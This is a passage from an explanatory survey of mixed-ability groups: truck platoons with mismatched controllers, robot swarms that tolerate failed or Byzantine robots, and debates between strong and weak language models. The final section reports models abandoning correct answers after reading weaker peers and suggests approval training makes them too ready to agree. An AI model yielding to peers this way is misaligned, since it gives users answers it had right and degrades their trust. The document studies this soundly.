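A test on a Swedish motorway shows why planning is useful. Three trucks with the same engine and nearly equal weights drove 45 kilometres without using information about the hills ahead. The two followers saved 4.1 and 6.5 per cent of their fuel overall, but on one hilly stretch the second truck used 4 per cent more than it would have alone. It met less air drag than the leader, so it rolled downhill faster and had to brake.

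Turri and colleagues then simulated a 45-tonne truck behind a 35-tonne one on the same road. With ordinary cruise control in the leader, the heavy truck used 90.2 per cent of the fuel it would have needed alone. This fell to 84.9 per cent when the leader planned ahead for itself, and to 78.0 per cent when the plan took both trucks into account. The stronger truck could therefore help the weaker one with an increase of only 0.2 percentage points in its own fuel use.

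### Mixing control software

Vehicles with identical brakes and engines can still work badly together if their manufacturers use different controllers. Ghiro and colleagues tested this with the three controllers mentioned earlier. Ploeg uses data only from the vehicle directly ahead and keeps a time gap of half a second. PATH also uses data from the leader, while GSBL uses data from the vehicle behind as well. Both keep a short, constant distance.

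In one simulation, a lead vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres per hour braked to a stop with three others behind it. Ghiro and colleagues compared the platoon's total gap length with that of four vehicles using ordinary adaptive cruise control. A score of 2 means the platoon needed half as much space between vehicles. The last column shows the score expected from simply adding up the gaps each controller keeps in a uniform platoon.

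| Followers, front to back | Score | Expected from adding gaps |
|---|---|---|
| GSBL, GSBL, GSBL | 7.07 | – |
| PATH, PATH, PATH | 7.06 | – |
| Ploeg, Ploeg, Ploeg | 2.22 | – |
| PATH, Ploeg, PATH | 4.09 | 4.09 |
| GSBL, GSBL, Ploeg | 2.22 | 4.09 |

Adding one Ploeg vehicle to a platoon of PATH vehicles creates one long gap and leaves the other gaps unchanged. But when a Ploeg vehicle follows two GSBL vehicles, the platoon is as inefficient as if all three used Ploeg.

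The cause is GSBL's use of data from the vehicle behind. A GSBL vehicle in the middle of a platoon behaves as if springs connected it to both neighbours, so at steady speed it settles where the gap in front equals the gap behind. The Ploeg vehicle at the back keeps a long gap, so the GSBL vehicle ahead of it drops back until its own front gap is equally long, and the same then happens to the next vehicle ahead. A PATH vehicle does not react to the gap behind it, so a long gap there does not spread forward.

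The Ploeg vehicle thus limits a PATH platoon without changing how the other members drive, whereas in a GSBL platoon its effect spreads to the other members. This spread does more damage in longer platoons. With six GSBL vehicles in front of one Ploeg vehicle, adding up the gaps predicts a score of 5.4, but the platoon scored 2.28. For a platoon of five PATH and two Ploeg followers, the same sum predicts 4.35, and the measured score was 4.36.

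Changing the order of the vehicles can reduce the problem. In another test, in which the leader's speed rose and fell regularly, a Ploeg vehicle did less harm in front of two GSBL vehicles than behind them. No vehicle was behind the last GSBL vehicle to pull it back, so the short gaps could remain short.

Mixing controllers made some gaps shorter than in a uniform platoon. In platoons of 16, it reduced the smallest gap during emergency braking by up to 3.65 metres, but no vehicles collided. All the vehicles had the same response delay, however, and the short gaps were only about 5 metres at full speed. A truck with weak brakes could not safely follow a car at that distance unless the car limited its braking.

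Ghiro and colleagues also simulated heavy traffic on a three-lane circular motorway 10 kilometres long. Platoons of 4, 8 or 16 vehicles made up between 25 and 75 per cent of the traffic and shared the road with vehicles on adaptive cruise control. Across 3,800 runs, the platoons increased the number of vehicles passing per hour at every traffic density. The benefit grew with the platoons' length and share of the traffic. Platoons with a random mix of controllers always did better than those using only the Ploeg controller.

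Some runs with very dense traffic ended in accidents, and all of those runs included GSBL vehicles. Ghiro and colleagues attribute some of the accidents to GSBL or adaptive cruise control and others to risky lane changes by vehicles outside the platoons. They left the interrupted runs out of the traffic figures, so those figures cover only runs without accidents. Manufacturers that want their vehicles to join mixed platoons would do better to choose a controller that uses data only from vehicles ahead.

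### Letting the gap stretch

A shared limit on acceleration makes every vehicle speed up as slowly as the weakest. The alternative is to let the weak vehicle fall behind and catch up later. Trakas and colleagues designed a controller that does this using only onboard sensors. Each follower normally keeps its gap within a narrow range that depends on its speed. If a follower cannot keep up even at full engine power, the controller temporarily allows a longer gap.

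In one simulation, 20 followers stopped and restarted behind a leader. Half weighed 2.6 tonnes and half weighed 0.4 tonnes, and the heavy vehicles could accelerate only a quarter as hard as the light ones. As the platoon moved off, the allowed range for the first heavy vehicle's gap widened from 0.6 to about 4.9 metres and later narrowed again. In a related test without this adjustment, the first follower reached the edge of its range about two seconds after the leader began to accelerate, at which point the controller would have called for unlimited force.

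The controller makes no such allowance for weak brakes. A vehicle that accelerates too slowly leaves a longer gap, which it can close later, but one that brakes too slowly may hit the vehicle ahead. The controller therefore always keeps enough room for braking. When a leader braked at 9 m/s² in front of followers limited to about 5.9 m/s², starting gaps of 20.9 metres at 18 m/s prevented a collision. However, the smallest gap shrank to 0.30 metres, which leaves little room for sensor errors.

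Trakas and colleagues also prove that vehicles under this controller cannot collide, but the proof requires very long time gaps. The proof covers a slow platoon with a gap of 5 seconds. For the platoon with large differences in weight, it would require more than 385 seconds, although 1.1 seconds worked in simulation. Their form of string stability is also weaker than usual, because each follower's speed is only guaranteed to stay within its predecessor's range plus a fixed allowance, and these allowances can add up along the platoon. In simulations with up to 100 followers, the largest difference from the leader's speed stopped growing after the first few vehicles in one case and by the twentieth in the other.

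Barkai and colleagues use a stretching gap for a different problem, in which a slow vehicle joins in front of a fast platoon. They designed it for small rail pods that may cruise three times as fast as they merge. The first pod behind the newcomer adds

(v₂² − v₁²)/(2a)

to its usual gap, where a is the deceleration that both pods can reach. If it travels at 15 metres per second behind a pod that merges at 5, and both can brake at 2 m/s², it should have 50 metres of extra room at first. This extra gap shrinks to nothing as the speeds become equal.

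Barkai and colleagues prove that if the first pod stays safe and never rolls backwards, the pods behind it also stay safe. They need to change only one controller, but the proof assumes identical pods and perfect communication. With unequal brakes, the truck would need extra distance even at the same speed as the car, because it would take longer to stop.

### Tests with real vehicles

Engineers have tested platoons on roads and tracks for years, but few vehicles form them today. Ghiro and colleagues note that an October 2023 recommendation from the engineering society SAE covers systems that keep a time gap under a driver's supervision. *Safely Optimizing Highway Traffic* reports that tests with heavy trucks 10 metres apart have found average fuel savings of 13 per cent.

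The shortest gaps come from tests at low speed. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* describes experiments in which production cars, some with combustion engines and some hybrids, pulled away together as if from a traffic light. They stayed less than 3 metres apart, with spacing errors below 20 centimetres. Each car used messages only from the one directly ahead, so disturbances could grow along the line. The design therefore limits the length of the platoon. Each car passes back a count of the vehicles in front, and a car whose count is too high starts a new platoon by switching to a longer time gap.

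The same study reports that the shortest time gap researchers have demonstrated at higher speeds with a mixed group of real vehicles is 0.3 seconds. At 25 metres per second, that is 7.5 metres, less than a quarter of the gap the truck needs behind a car that can brake at full force. A mixed platoon could drive that close only if the car limited its braking or the truck went first.

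## Keeping a robot swarm working with slow, failed or deceptive robots

A robot swarm, unlike a platoon of vehicles, usually has more robots than its task requires. For some tasks and some failures, this redundancy makes the swarm robust, because the other robots can carry on when one breaks down. Researchers often argue that swarms are robust for this reason, but Winfield and Nembrini pointed out in *Safety in Numbers* that papers made the claim more often than they supported it. A robot that breaks only partly, or that sends false reports, can do far more harm than one that stops working altogether.

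### Tasks where spare robots are enough

Amir and Bruckstein (2019), in *Fast Uniform Dispersion of a Crash-prone Swarm*, analysed a task where redundancy works well. Robots enter an unknown area one by one, and the swarm has finished once a robot has settled at every place in it. Any robot may crash while it moves. If the number of crashes up to time t never exceeds ct/4, where c is below 1, a swarm with a large number n of places to fill almost certainly finishes within about

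8n/(1 − c)

units of time, in which each robot acts once per unit on average. With c at 0.5, this limit is twice as long as it would be without crashes. In one simulation with 62 places and c at 0.8, 56 per cent of the robots that entered crashed, yet the others filled every place in 613 units of time.

The proof assumes an unlimited supply of new robots and a clear path around the crashed ones. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, simulated swarms without these advantages. The robots had 15 minutes to collect items in an arena 10 metres square and carry them to a base. When the motors of six out of ten robots wore out in an open arena, each healthy robot still collected a median of 11 items over ten runs, compared with 10 when no robot failed. The faulty robots collected only one each, so the swarm lost only their work.

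The result was different when the robots had to pass through corridors and could find their position only through a chain of neighbours reaching back to the base. In a swarm of ten, two robots with failing motors reduced the median number of items collected per healthy robot from four to zero. In a swarm of twenty with four such robots, each healthy robot still collected five items. Spare robots helped in this case because the larger swarm still had enough robots to form the chain and keep the corridors open.

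### A robot with broken motors and working signals

Adding robots helps less when a broken robot influences the healthy ones. Bjerknes and Winfield studied this in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, using ten small two-wheeled robots called e-pucks. The swarm had to move to an infrared beacon, but no robot could sense the beacon's direction. Each robot could detect only whether the beacon's light reached it or another robot blocked the light.

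Two rules were enough to move the group:

1. Every robot flashes an infrared signal. A robot that has not had to avoid anything for 2.5 seconds turns towards the middle of the signals around it, which keeps the swarm together.
2. Robots in the beacon's light keep slightly further from their neighbours than robots in shadow do. This small difference pushes the whole group towards the beacon.

The movement comes from the robots' effect on each other, so it needs at least five of them.

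A robot that fails completely is just an obstacle for the others to drive around. If only its motors fail, it keeps flashing and its neighbours keep turning back towards it, so it anchors the swarm. Bjerknes and Winfield ran each case ten times and measured how long the rest of the swarm took to get away. They called this the self-repair time, although no robot repairs another.

| Failure | Mean time to get away |
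|---|---|
| Comparison: a failure that causes no delay | 328 s |
| One robot fails completely | 387 s |
| Two robots fail completely | 453 s |
| One robot loses only its motors | 879 s |
| Two robots lose only their motors | 1,279 s, but four of the ten runs never reached the beacon |

A single motor failure delayed the swarm by about nine minutes, compared with about one minute for a single complete failure. This difference is large even though times varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 417 seconds for a single motor failure. When two robots lost their motors, up to three healthy robots never left them, even in runs where the rest of the swarm reached the beacon.

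This is an example of spread, because the rule that normally holds the swarm together also lets the broken robot disrupt how its healthy neighbours move.

### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

If a swarm needs at least k of its N robots and they fail independently, the chance that enough of them still work after time t is

P = Σ [N! / (i! (N − i)!)] × pⁱ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, with p = e^(−t/M),

where the sum runs from i = k to N and M is a robot's average time to failure. Bjerknes and Winfield set M at eight hours, based on a two-year record of 13 robots from three manufacturers. A swarm of ten that needs five then has a 99.5 per cent chance of still working after 100 minutes and a 92 per cent chance after 200. With k fixed at five, adding robots would always improve these figures.

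This calculation leaves out the time the swarm spends anchored to a broken robot. The swarm's width grows with the square root of N, the number of robots, so a larger swarm has further to go to get clear. Its speed also falls by the same factor, so the time to get away grows in proportion to N. From the trials with one motor failure, Bjerknes and Winfield estimated this time at 87.9 seconds per robot. More robots can fail during that time. Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that the swarm would survive if no more than a tenth of its robots failed.

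Their formula gives these results with an average time to failure of eight hours:

| Robots | Time to get away | Expected failures in that time | Failures the swarm can survive | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 min | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 min | 4.6 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 80 | 117 min | 17.3 | 8 | below 0.01 |

Doubling the swarm doubles the number of failures it can survive, but it also doubles the number of robots that might fail and the time during which they might fail. Expected failures therefore rise almost fourfold.

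More reliable robots raise the limit. If they lasted 24 hours on average, a swarm of 70 would have a reliability of 0.9. Changing the way robots fail would also help. A complete failure causes a shorter delay, 38.7 seconds per robot. With that delay, the same formula gives a swarm of 40 a reliability of 0.94 instead of 0.51, even if its robots fail just as often. A robot that noticed its own motor failure could therefore help the swarm by switching off its signals.

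The exact figures for large swarms are uncertain because the limit of one tenth comes from trials with ten robots. The delay also depends on these particular movement rules. Bjerknes and Winfield still expect the same problem in any swarm where robots can fail faster than the group can get away from the failed ones.

### Getting failing robots out of the way

Millard (2016) also notes that partial failures can cause problems that adding more robots will not solve. He developed a method for robots to detect faults in each other. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, including synchronised flashing lights, shared sensor data and comparisons of a robot's actual and simulated behaviour.

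Once the swarm has detected a faulty robot, the simplest response is to shut it down. This frees the neighbours it was holding back but leaves an obstacle. O'Keeffe found that shut-down robots could block corridors completely, especially because replacements kept arriving and failing in the same places. In the open arena, healthy robots spent longer near a shut-down robot while they steered around it, so they were more likely to break down there and make the obstacle bigger.

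O'Keeffe proposes instead that a robot return to base while it can still drive. In his simulations, dirt and wear gradually slowed the robots' motors or shortened the range of their sensors. It was usually best for a robot to return when its most degraded part was at 60 to 80 per cent of full condition. Robots that waited longer worked slowly and had trouble getting back, while those that left earlier wasted time on unnecessary trips.

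With an automatic fault detector, sending robots home produced at least 64 per cent more items than shutting them down in every case but one. The exception was a swarm of five, which had too few robots to properly form the chain of neighbours it needed for navigation. This comparison favours sending robots home, because the detector often raised the alarm while a robot could still do useful work. O'Keeffe therefore also compared the method with shutting robots down at the best possible moment, using perfect fault detection. Apart from the swarm of five, sending robots home then did between 16 per cent worse and 50 per cent better. Robots that return can also go back to work after maintenance, if they have a base within reach.

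### Reorganising after heavy losses

Some swarms can keep working after losing most of their robots. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (Zhu, Oguz and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which flying and ground robots arrange themselves in a hierarchy. Each robot sends sensor data to the one above it and receives instructions in return. The robot at the top, called the brain, coordinates the group. If the brain fails, the nearest robot takes over with the same goals, and the others rearrange their connections.

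In simulation, 65 robots had to move through a narrowing passage and find an object at the far end. Each robot, including the one acting as the brain, had a one-third chance of failing in 50 runs and a two-thirds chance in another 50. At the higher rate, the swarm lost about 43 robots on average. In all 100 runs, the working robots that were not stuck reorganised themselves and continued. The swarm also recovered when every robot lost its vision or its radio for 30 seconds, and left behind at most three robots.

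Five trials with real robots gave similar results but also showed a drawback of a hierarchy. The other robots stayed connected when a ground robot failed, but when a flying robot failed, some of the ground robots below it lost contact with the group. The rest could continue.

These results do not contradict Bjerknes and Winfield's, because the failed robots shut down completely and no longer moved or sent signals or instructions. A flying robot that stayed in its place and sent wrong positions to the robots below it would be a harder test. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) has a similar limit. It reports that a trained swarm continued to forage, pass through a corridor and carry out rescues after some robots failed, but describes these as representative tests rather than a worst-case guarantee.

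### Filtering out extreme reports

Robots often agree on a measurement, such as the position of a target, by repeatedly averaging their own value with their neighbours'. One Byzantine robot can ruin this by always reporting the same false value, which pulls the others' estimates towards it. Several such robots may also coordinate their reports, unlike the honest but weak voters considered earlier.

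The usual defence is the Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced algorithm, or W-MSR. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed how well it works. The designer first chooses F, the number of deceptive robots to allow for. Each honest robot then repeats these steps:

1. It collects its neighbours' current values.
2. Among the values higher than its own, it drops the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
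3. It does the same with the F lowest values below its own.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own and sends the result to its neighbours.

Suppose a robot has a value of 10 and receives 9, 10, 11 and 40. Plain averaging would give

(10 + 9 + 10 + 11 + 40)/5 = 16.

With F set to 1, the robot drops 40 and 9 and gets

(10 + 10 + 11)/3 = 10.33.

The robot does not need to work out which neighbour is deceptive. If the deceptive neighbour had reported 10.9 instead of 40, the robot would have kept the value, but with little effect. Whenever the robot keeps a false value above its own, it has dropped F others at least as high. At most F neighbours are deceptive, and one of them sent the value that was kept, so at least one of the dropped values came from an honest robot. The false value therefore lies within the range of honest ones. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that honest robots' values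 always stay within the range of their starting values.

This protection fails if F is too small. If the same robot received 9, 10, 40 and 40, it would drop only one of the two false 40s, and its new value would be 20.

### Which networks allow agreement

Filtering can also prevent honest robots from agreeing. For example, five honest robots might start at 0 and another five at 10, with each robot hearing the four others in its own group and one robot in the other group. With F set to 1, every robot drops the single value from the other group because it is the most extreme, so the two groups never agree.

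This network is well connected by the usual measure, because breaking it apart requires removing at least five robots. But no robot hears enough from outside its own group, as *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) explains for a similar example. Researchers therefore use a different measure, r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of robots in it, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside that group. This network is only 1-robust, because no robot in either group of five has more than one neighbour outside its group.

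A (2F + 1)-robust network guarantees agreement if each honest robot has at most F deceptive neighbours. For example, a 3-robust network is enough when F is 1. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) notes that the same condition is enough when the whole swarm contains at most F deceptive robots, even if they tell different neighbours different things.

LeBlanc and colleagues found the exact requirement for a weaker attack, in which at most F robots in the whole swarm are deceptive and each sends the same value to all its neighbours. The network has to be (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. For any two separate groups, this means that at least one of the following is true:

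- Every robot in one of the groups has at least F + 1 neighbours outside its own group.
- The two groups together contain at least F + 1 robots that do.

If the network meets this condition, the honest robots will agree. Otherwise, some combinations of starting values and attacks will prevent agreement. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) describes a computer-checked proof of agreement under W-MSR, which filled in several steps missing from the original proof.

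These conditions may be hard for mobile robots to meet, because their neighbours change as they move. A swarm that spreads out to search a building may become too sparse to reach agreement when it covers the most ground.

### Discarding the only robot that saw something

The value of 40 in the example could have been true. If the numbers were gas readings and one robot were next to the leak, the other robots would still drop its reading. W-MSR does not distinguish a deceptive robot from a correct one that alone has detected something important.

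A swarm that allows for F deceptive robots responds to a change only after at least F + 1 honest robots have observed it independently. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) simulated 200 honest robots trying to follow a moving target while 100 deceptive ones reported false positions. With F at 100, a change needed 101 honest witnesses, and news of the target's movements could not spread through the swarm. With F at 15, some honest robots tracked the target, but others had more than 15 deceptive neighbours, followed false reports and passed on misleading values themselves.

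Swarms that search for rare events need another way to deal with false reports. They can check who sent them.

### Blocking robots by mutual accusation

Wardega and colleagues designed a protocol in which robots accuse each other of lying, and every robot uses the accusations to draw up its own list of robots to ignore. In the tracking task, a robot makes an accusation when, for example:

- it reaches the reported position and sees no target;
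- it can see the target somewhere else;
- two reports from the same robot would mean that the target had moved impossibly fast.

Robots sign their accusations and pass on the ones they receive until every robot has them. Deceptive robots can make accusations too, so the others cannot believe every accuser. But if honest robots never accuse each other, at least one robot in each accusation is deceptive. Each robot therefore looks for the largest set of pairs of accuser and accused in which no robot appears twice, and blocks both members of each pair.

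Wardega and colleagues illustrate this with seven robots, numbered 0 to 6, where 1 and 6 are deceptive. Robot 3 sees the target and accuses both 1 and 6. Robot 0 goes to the place that robot 1 reported, finds nothing and accuses it. Robot 5 checks robot 6's report in the same way and accuses robot 6. At most two pairs of accuser and accused can be formed without using a robot twice. The swarm chooses 0 with 1 and 3 with 6, so it blocks those four robots and still trusts 2, 4 and 5.

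The blocked honest robots can still move towards the target and pass on messages from trusted robots. But the swarm has blocked robot 3, the only one that had seen the target, so another robot has to find the target. Pairing robot 0 with 1 and robot 5 with 6 would have given an equally large set and kept robot 3's report. The protocol needs only one trusted witness, while W-MSR needs F + 1, but it can still block the only witness available.

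The swarm can block every deceptive robot only if, for any group of deceptive robots, at least as many different honest robots have accused members of that group or been accused by them. Each deceptive robot can then be paired with a different honest one, and the swarm blocks equal numbers of both. It therefore can't block more deceptive robots than it has honest ones, and if exactly half the robots are deceptive, blocking them all would leave no trusted robots.

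| Simulated task | Honest robots | Deceptive robots, all blocked | Honest robots still trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a target | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Synchronising clocks | 100 | 45 | 55 |
| Working out positions | 120 | 50 | 70 |

The last column follows from the one-to-one pairing. In all three tasks, the honest robots' errors returned to a low level once they had blocked all the deceptive ones, but the attacks worked until then. In the clock task, a false report could throw clocks off by the full 1,000 time steps the attackers intended, and the honest robots took about 400 steps to block every attacker.

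The protocol does not require anyone to choose F in advance, but accusations must reach every honest robot even when deceptive ones refuse to pass them on. A trusted authority must also give each robot an identity before the mission, so that an attacker cannot make accusations under invented identities.

### Deciding by reputation

A gentler form of exclusion reduces a robot's influence without blocking it. In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a swarm whose members may belong to different owners and must agree on facts about the world. In their experiments, 12 robots had to determine the colour of a "valuable" landmark, which was red, with green and blue landmarks as distractions.

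Each robot starts with an equal number of reputation tokens. The robots keep a shared record of reports and tokens on a blockchain, a ledger of which every robot holds a copy. They reach a decision as follows:

1. A robot that reads a landmark reports its colour, votes on whether it is valuable and deposits a fixed share of its tokens.
2. The system groups similar colours into one proposal.
3. Once a proposal has two thirds of the deposits it would have if every robot took part, the side with more deposited tokens wins.
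4. Robots on the winning side get their deposits back and divide those of the losing side. They may also receive new tokens, which reduces the relative influence of robots that did not vote.

The two-thirds threshold balances protection against two attacks. If it were higher, attackers with less than a third of the tokens could prevent decisions by staying silent. If it were lower, they could win a vote with less than a third, because winning takes only half of the deposits counted. The system can therefore tolerate attackers holding up to one third of the tokens, which at the start means 4 of the 12 robots.

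At that limit, one honest mistake can let the attackers win. Suppose each robot deposits one token, so a decision requires eight. If four attackers vote for a lie and four honest robots vote against it, the result is a tie. If one honest robot misreads a colour and votes with the attackers, the lie wins five to three.

Pacheco and colleagues ran 200 trials with real robots, 160 of them with between one and four attackers. The attackers never gained control, whether they lied, stayed silent, did both or physically got in the way. With one or two attackers, decisions took less than 50 per cent longer, but three or four slowed the swarm much more. In 400 longer simulations with four attackers, the attackers gained control in five, finishing with more than 60 per cent of the tokens. Only 40 of the real trials had four attackers, too few to rule out the same failure rate.

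In the other 395 simulations, the attackers gradually lost influence. The average time to reach a decision fell from 6 minutes for the first decision to 3.7 minutes after about five decisions, and the number of reports needed fell from 22 to 13.

Attackers could also use their bodies, for example when several of them formed a wall in front of the red landmark. These attackers were harder to penalise, losing tokens more slowly than attackers that lied openly. Pacheco and colleagues suggest that robots could report physical attacks and vote on which robots were responsible, but describe such attacks as an open problem.

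### Honest robots that lose their place

Every form of exclusion can remove the wrong robot. The blocklist protocol does so by design, because it blocks the accuser along with the accused, and this may do serious harm if the honest accusers have abilities that few other robots share. In the clock task, only 50 of the 100 honest robots had accurate reference clocks, and only those 50 could make honest accusations. Unless the deceptive robots also made accusations, blocking all 45 of them would have meant blocking 45 of these 50 robots as well.

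Partly broken robots make the problem worse because the blocklist's guarantee depends on honest robots never making false accusations. If a robot with a dirty camera fails to see the target and accuses a correct witness, the swarm may block both robots even though neither lied. Wardega and colleagues leave mistaken accusations like this to future work.

Permanent exclusion also accumulates errors over time. If a fault detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy robots every hour, a swarm that permanently excludes them will lose 21 per cent of its healthy robots in a day. Pacheco and colleagues give false alarms as their reason for not expelling robots. In their system, a robot with a low reputation can still vote and earn its tokens back. The swarm can still reject correct reports, as it did in the real trials with two proposals based on honest but noisy readings of the red landmark.

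Letting every robot continue also gives persistent attackers more chances. An attacker willing to lose all its tokens can keep making false proposals, which take up the limited slots for open proposals. Pacheco and colleagues suggest that robots with a low reputation could lose the right to make proposals but still vote on other robots' proposals, which would leave them a way to recover.

If a fault comes and goes, exclusion can be temporary. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for swarms that receive position information from a leader through a chain of robots. Each robot sets up a backup chain before a fault occurs and compares the information from both chains. If the two differ too much, the robot uses the backup until the original chain recovers. The method kept simulated formations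 of 20 robots in shape with few false alarms, but it assumes that the leader has no faults.

### How many deceptive robots a gathering swarm can tolerate

Deceptive robots can disrupt a swarm's task just by moving, without sending any messages. In the gathering problem, for example, all honest robots have to meet at one point and stay there. They cannot communicate, remember earlier positions or tell each other apart, but each can see where all the robots are and how many stand at each point.

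Frei, Sudo and Wada (2026) prove in *Byzantine Resilience of Robot Gathering under Round-Robin Scheduling* that honest robots following a simple rule called ToMax always gather if the number of deceptive robots is no more than √n/2, rounded down, where n is the total number of robots. Earlier work had guaranteed this for only one deceptive robot, however large the swarm. Under ToMax, each honest robot goes to the point with the most robots, or stays if it is already there. If several points tie, it moves to one of them other than its own. The proof assumes that robots move one at a time in a fixed order and always reach their destination.

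In the proof, honest robots that come directly after one another in the order always stand together after their first full turn, so one can treat them as a block.

1. When a block moves to a point, that point's lead over every other point is at least the size of the block. A deceptive robot can reduce the lead by at most 2 per turn, by leaving the point and joining a rival. If the block has more than 2f robots, the lead lasts for the whole round, and every honest robot joins it.
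2. Any block that keeps moving forever must therefore have at most 2f robots. The deceptive robots divide the order into at most f blocks, so fewer than half the swarm can keep moving when n is at least 4f².
3. All honest robots that eventually stop must stop at the same point. They make up more than half the swarm, so no other point can attract as many robots, and the remaining honest robots have to join them.

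The fixed order is essential. Suppose two honest robots are at one point, two are at another, and a single deceptive robot gets two turns per round. The deceptive robot can join each pair just before its turn, so both pairs are always in the largest group when they act and never move. Frei and colleagues use this example to disprove a 2006 claim that the same strategy works under less regular orders for any odd number of robots from five upwards.

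They also prove that ToMax cannot guarantee success with more than (n + 1)/3 deceptive robots, and that no rule can with more than (n − 1)/2, both rounded down. Earlier researchers had shown that a different method tolerates up to (n − 1)/3 deceptive robots when all robots move at the same time.

| Robots in total | Proven safe for ToMax | Upper limit for ToMax | Upper limit for any rule | Proven safe when all move at once |
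|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 100 | 5 | 33 | 49 | 33 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 3,333 | 4,999 | 3,333 |

The number of deceptive robots that a swarm is proven to tolerate rises with the swarm's size but falls as a share of it, from 5 per cent of 100 robots to 0.5 per cent of 10,000. Nobody has yet proved whether robots that take turns can tolerate a fixed share of deceptive members at every swarm size, with ToMax or a better rule.

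## Deciding whether to add a weaker language model to a group

Whether a weaker language model helps or harms a group depends on who reads its answers and how they use them. If the group only counts answers, a wrong one wastes one vote, but if the other models read it before voting, it may also change how they vote.

### Four ways to pool answers

In a vote, every model answers alone and the most common answer wins. The formulas given earlier show when a weak voter improves the result. Because the models never see each other's answers, a weak one can make the result worse but can't lead the others into its mistakes. Voting needs answers that can match exactly, such as a number or an option on a multiple-choice test.

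In a debate, each model first answers alone. In each later round, it reads the others' answers and reasoning and writes a new answer. The group usually votes after the last round.

Free discussion has fewer rules. The models speak in turn and may propose, object or bargain, and nobody tells them who should lead.

In the remaining method, several models write drafts and one model reads them all. That model either merges the drafts into a new answer or selects one unchanged. This also works for essays, plans and other answers that a group can't tally as votes.

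### Debates between strong and weak models

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested debates among GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, three small models of unequal ability. They used 100 random questions from each of three tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge). They repeated everything with five random seeds. Working alone on MMLU, GPT-4o-mini got 82.6 per cent right, Llama 55.6 per cent and Mistral 34.0 per cent.

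The table compares a vote on the models' first answers with a vote after debate, in per cent.

| Group | MMLU, before → after debate | GSM8K, before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Llama | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 3 GPT | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
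| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| One of each | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

When two Llamas and a Mistral debated, their MMLU score fell from 51.8 per cent in the vote to 43.6 per cent, 12 points below a single Llama working alone. Three Llamas also lost 3.8 points by debating, so Mistral explains only part of the fall. Replacing the third Llama with a Mistral lowered the score by 9.8 points in the vote and by 14.2 points after debate. The extra 4.4 points suggest that Mistral made the Llamas' own answers worse. The extra loss was 3.4 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on CommonSenseQA. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so none of these three differences would be convincing alone, but all are in the same direction.

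Other mixed groups gained from debate. A group with one of each model improved by 5.6 points on MMLU and 3.4 on GSM8K, and a group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas also improved on both. The other models in these groups can easily outvote the strongest one, but it may persuade them in a debate.

However, these gains are relative to the same group's vote. After debate, only one mixed group beat GPT-4o-mini alone on any test. That group, two GPT-4o-minis and a Llama, scored 94.6 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 93.2 per cent for GPT-4o-mini alone, a difference within the margin of error. Across the seven mixed groups and three tests, debate lowered accuracy in 15 of 21 cases and raised it in the other 6. On CommonSenseQA it lowered the accuracy of every group, including those made up of three copies of the same model.

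Mixed debates gave better results in experiments with more capable models. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) combined strong and weak models from the same company on BrowseComp-Plus, a web research test: GPT-5 with GPT-5 nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Company | Only strong models debate | Strong and weak models debate |
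|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Anthropic | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Google | 0.43 | 0.42 |

Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed groups, some of which combined models from different companies. Mixed groups that debated scored 2.0 points higher on average than groups of only strong models, while those in which one agent coordinated the others scored 12.6 points lower. Kim and colleagues attribute most of the small gain in debate to the stronger models in each group, so the gain is weak evidence that the weaker models contributed much.

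### Why right answers turn into wrong ones

Wynn and colleagues also counted how often models changed their answers between rounds, and in most groups more answers changed from right to wrong than the reverse. In one example, GPT-4o-mini had to compare the chance of rolling more than 3 on a die with the chance of rolling two even numbers in a row. It correctly calculated the chance of two even numbers as one half times one half. After reading answers from a Llama model and a Mistral model, it changed the second factor to one third, as if the first even number could not come up again.

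Wynn and colleagues suspect that training on human approval makes models too ready to agree, but they did not test this explanation. The counts can also mislead, because a strong model that starts with 90 right answers out of 100 can lose 90 but gain only 10.

A formula in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, allows for this. Let p be a model's accuracy before a round of debate, a the chance that it corrects a wrong answer during the round, and b the chance that it abandons a right one. Its accuracy then changes by

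(1 − p)a − pb,

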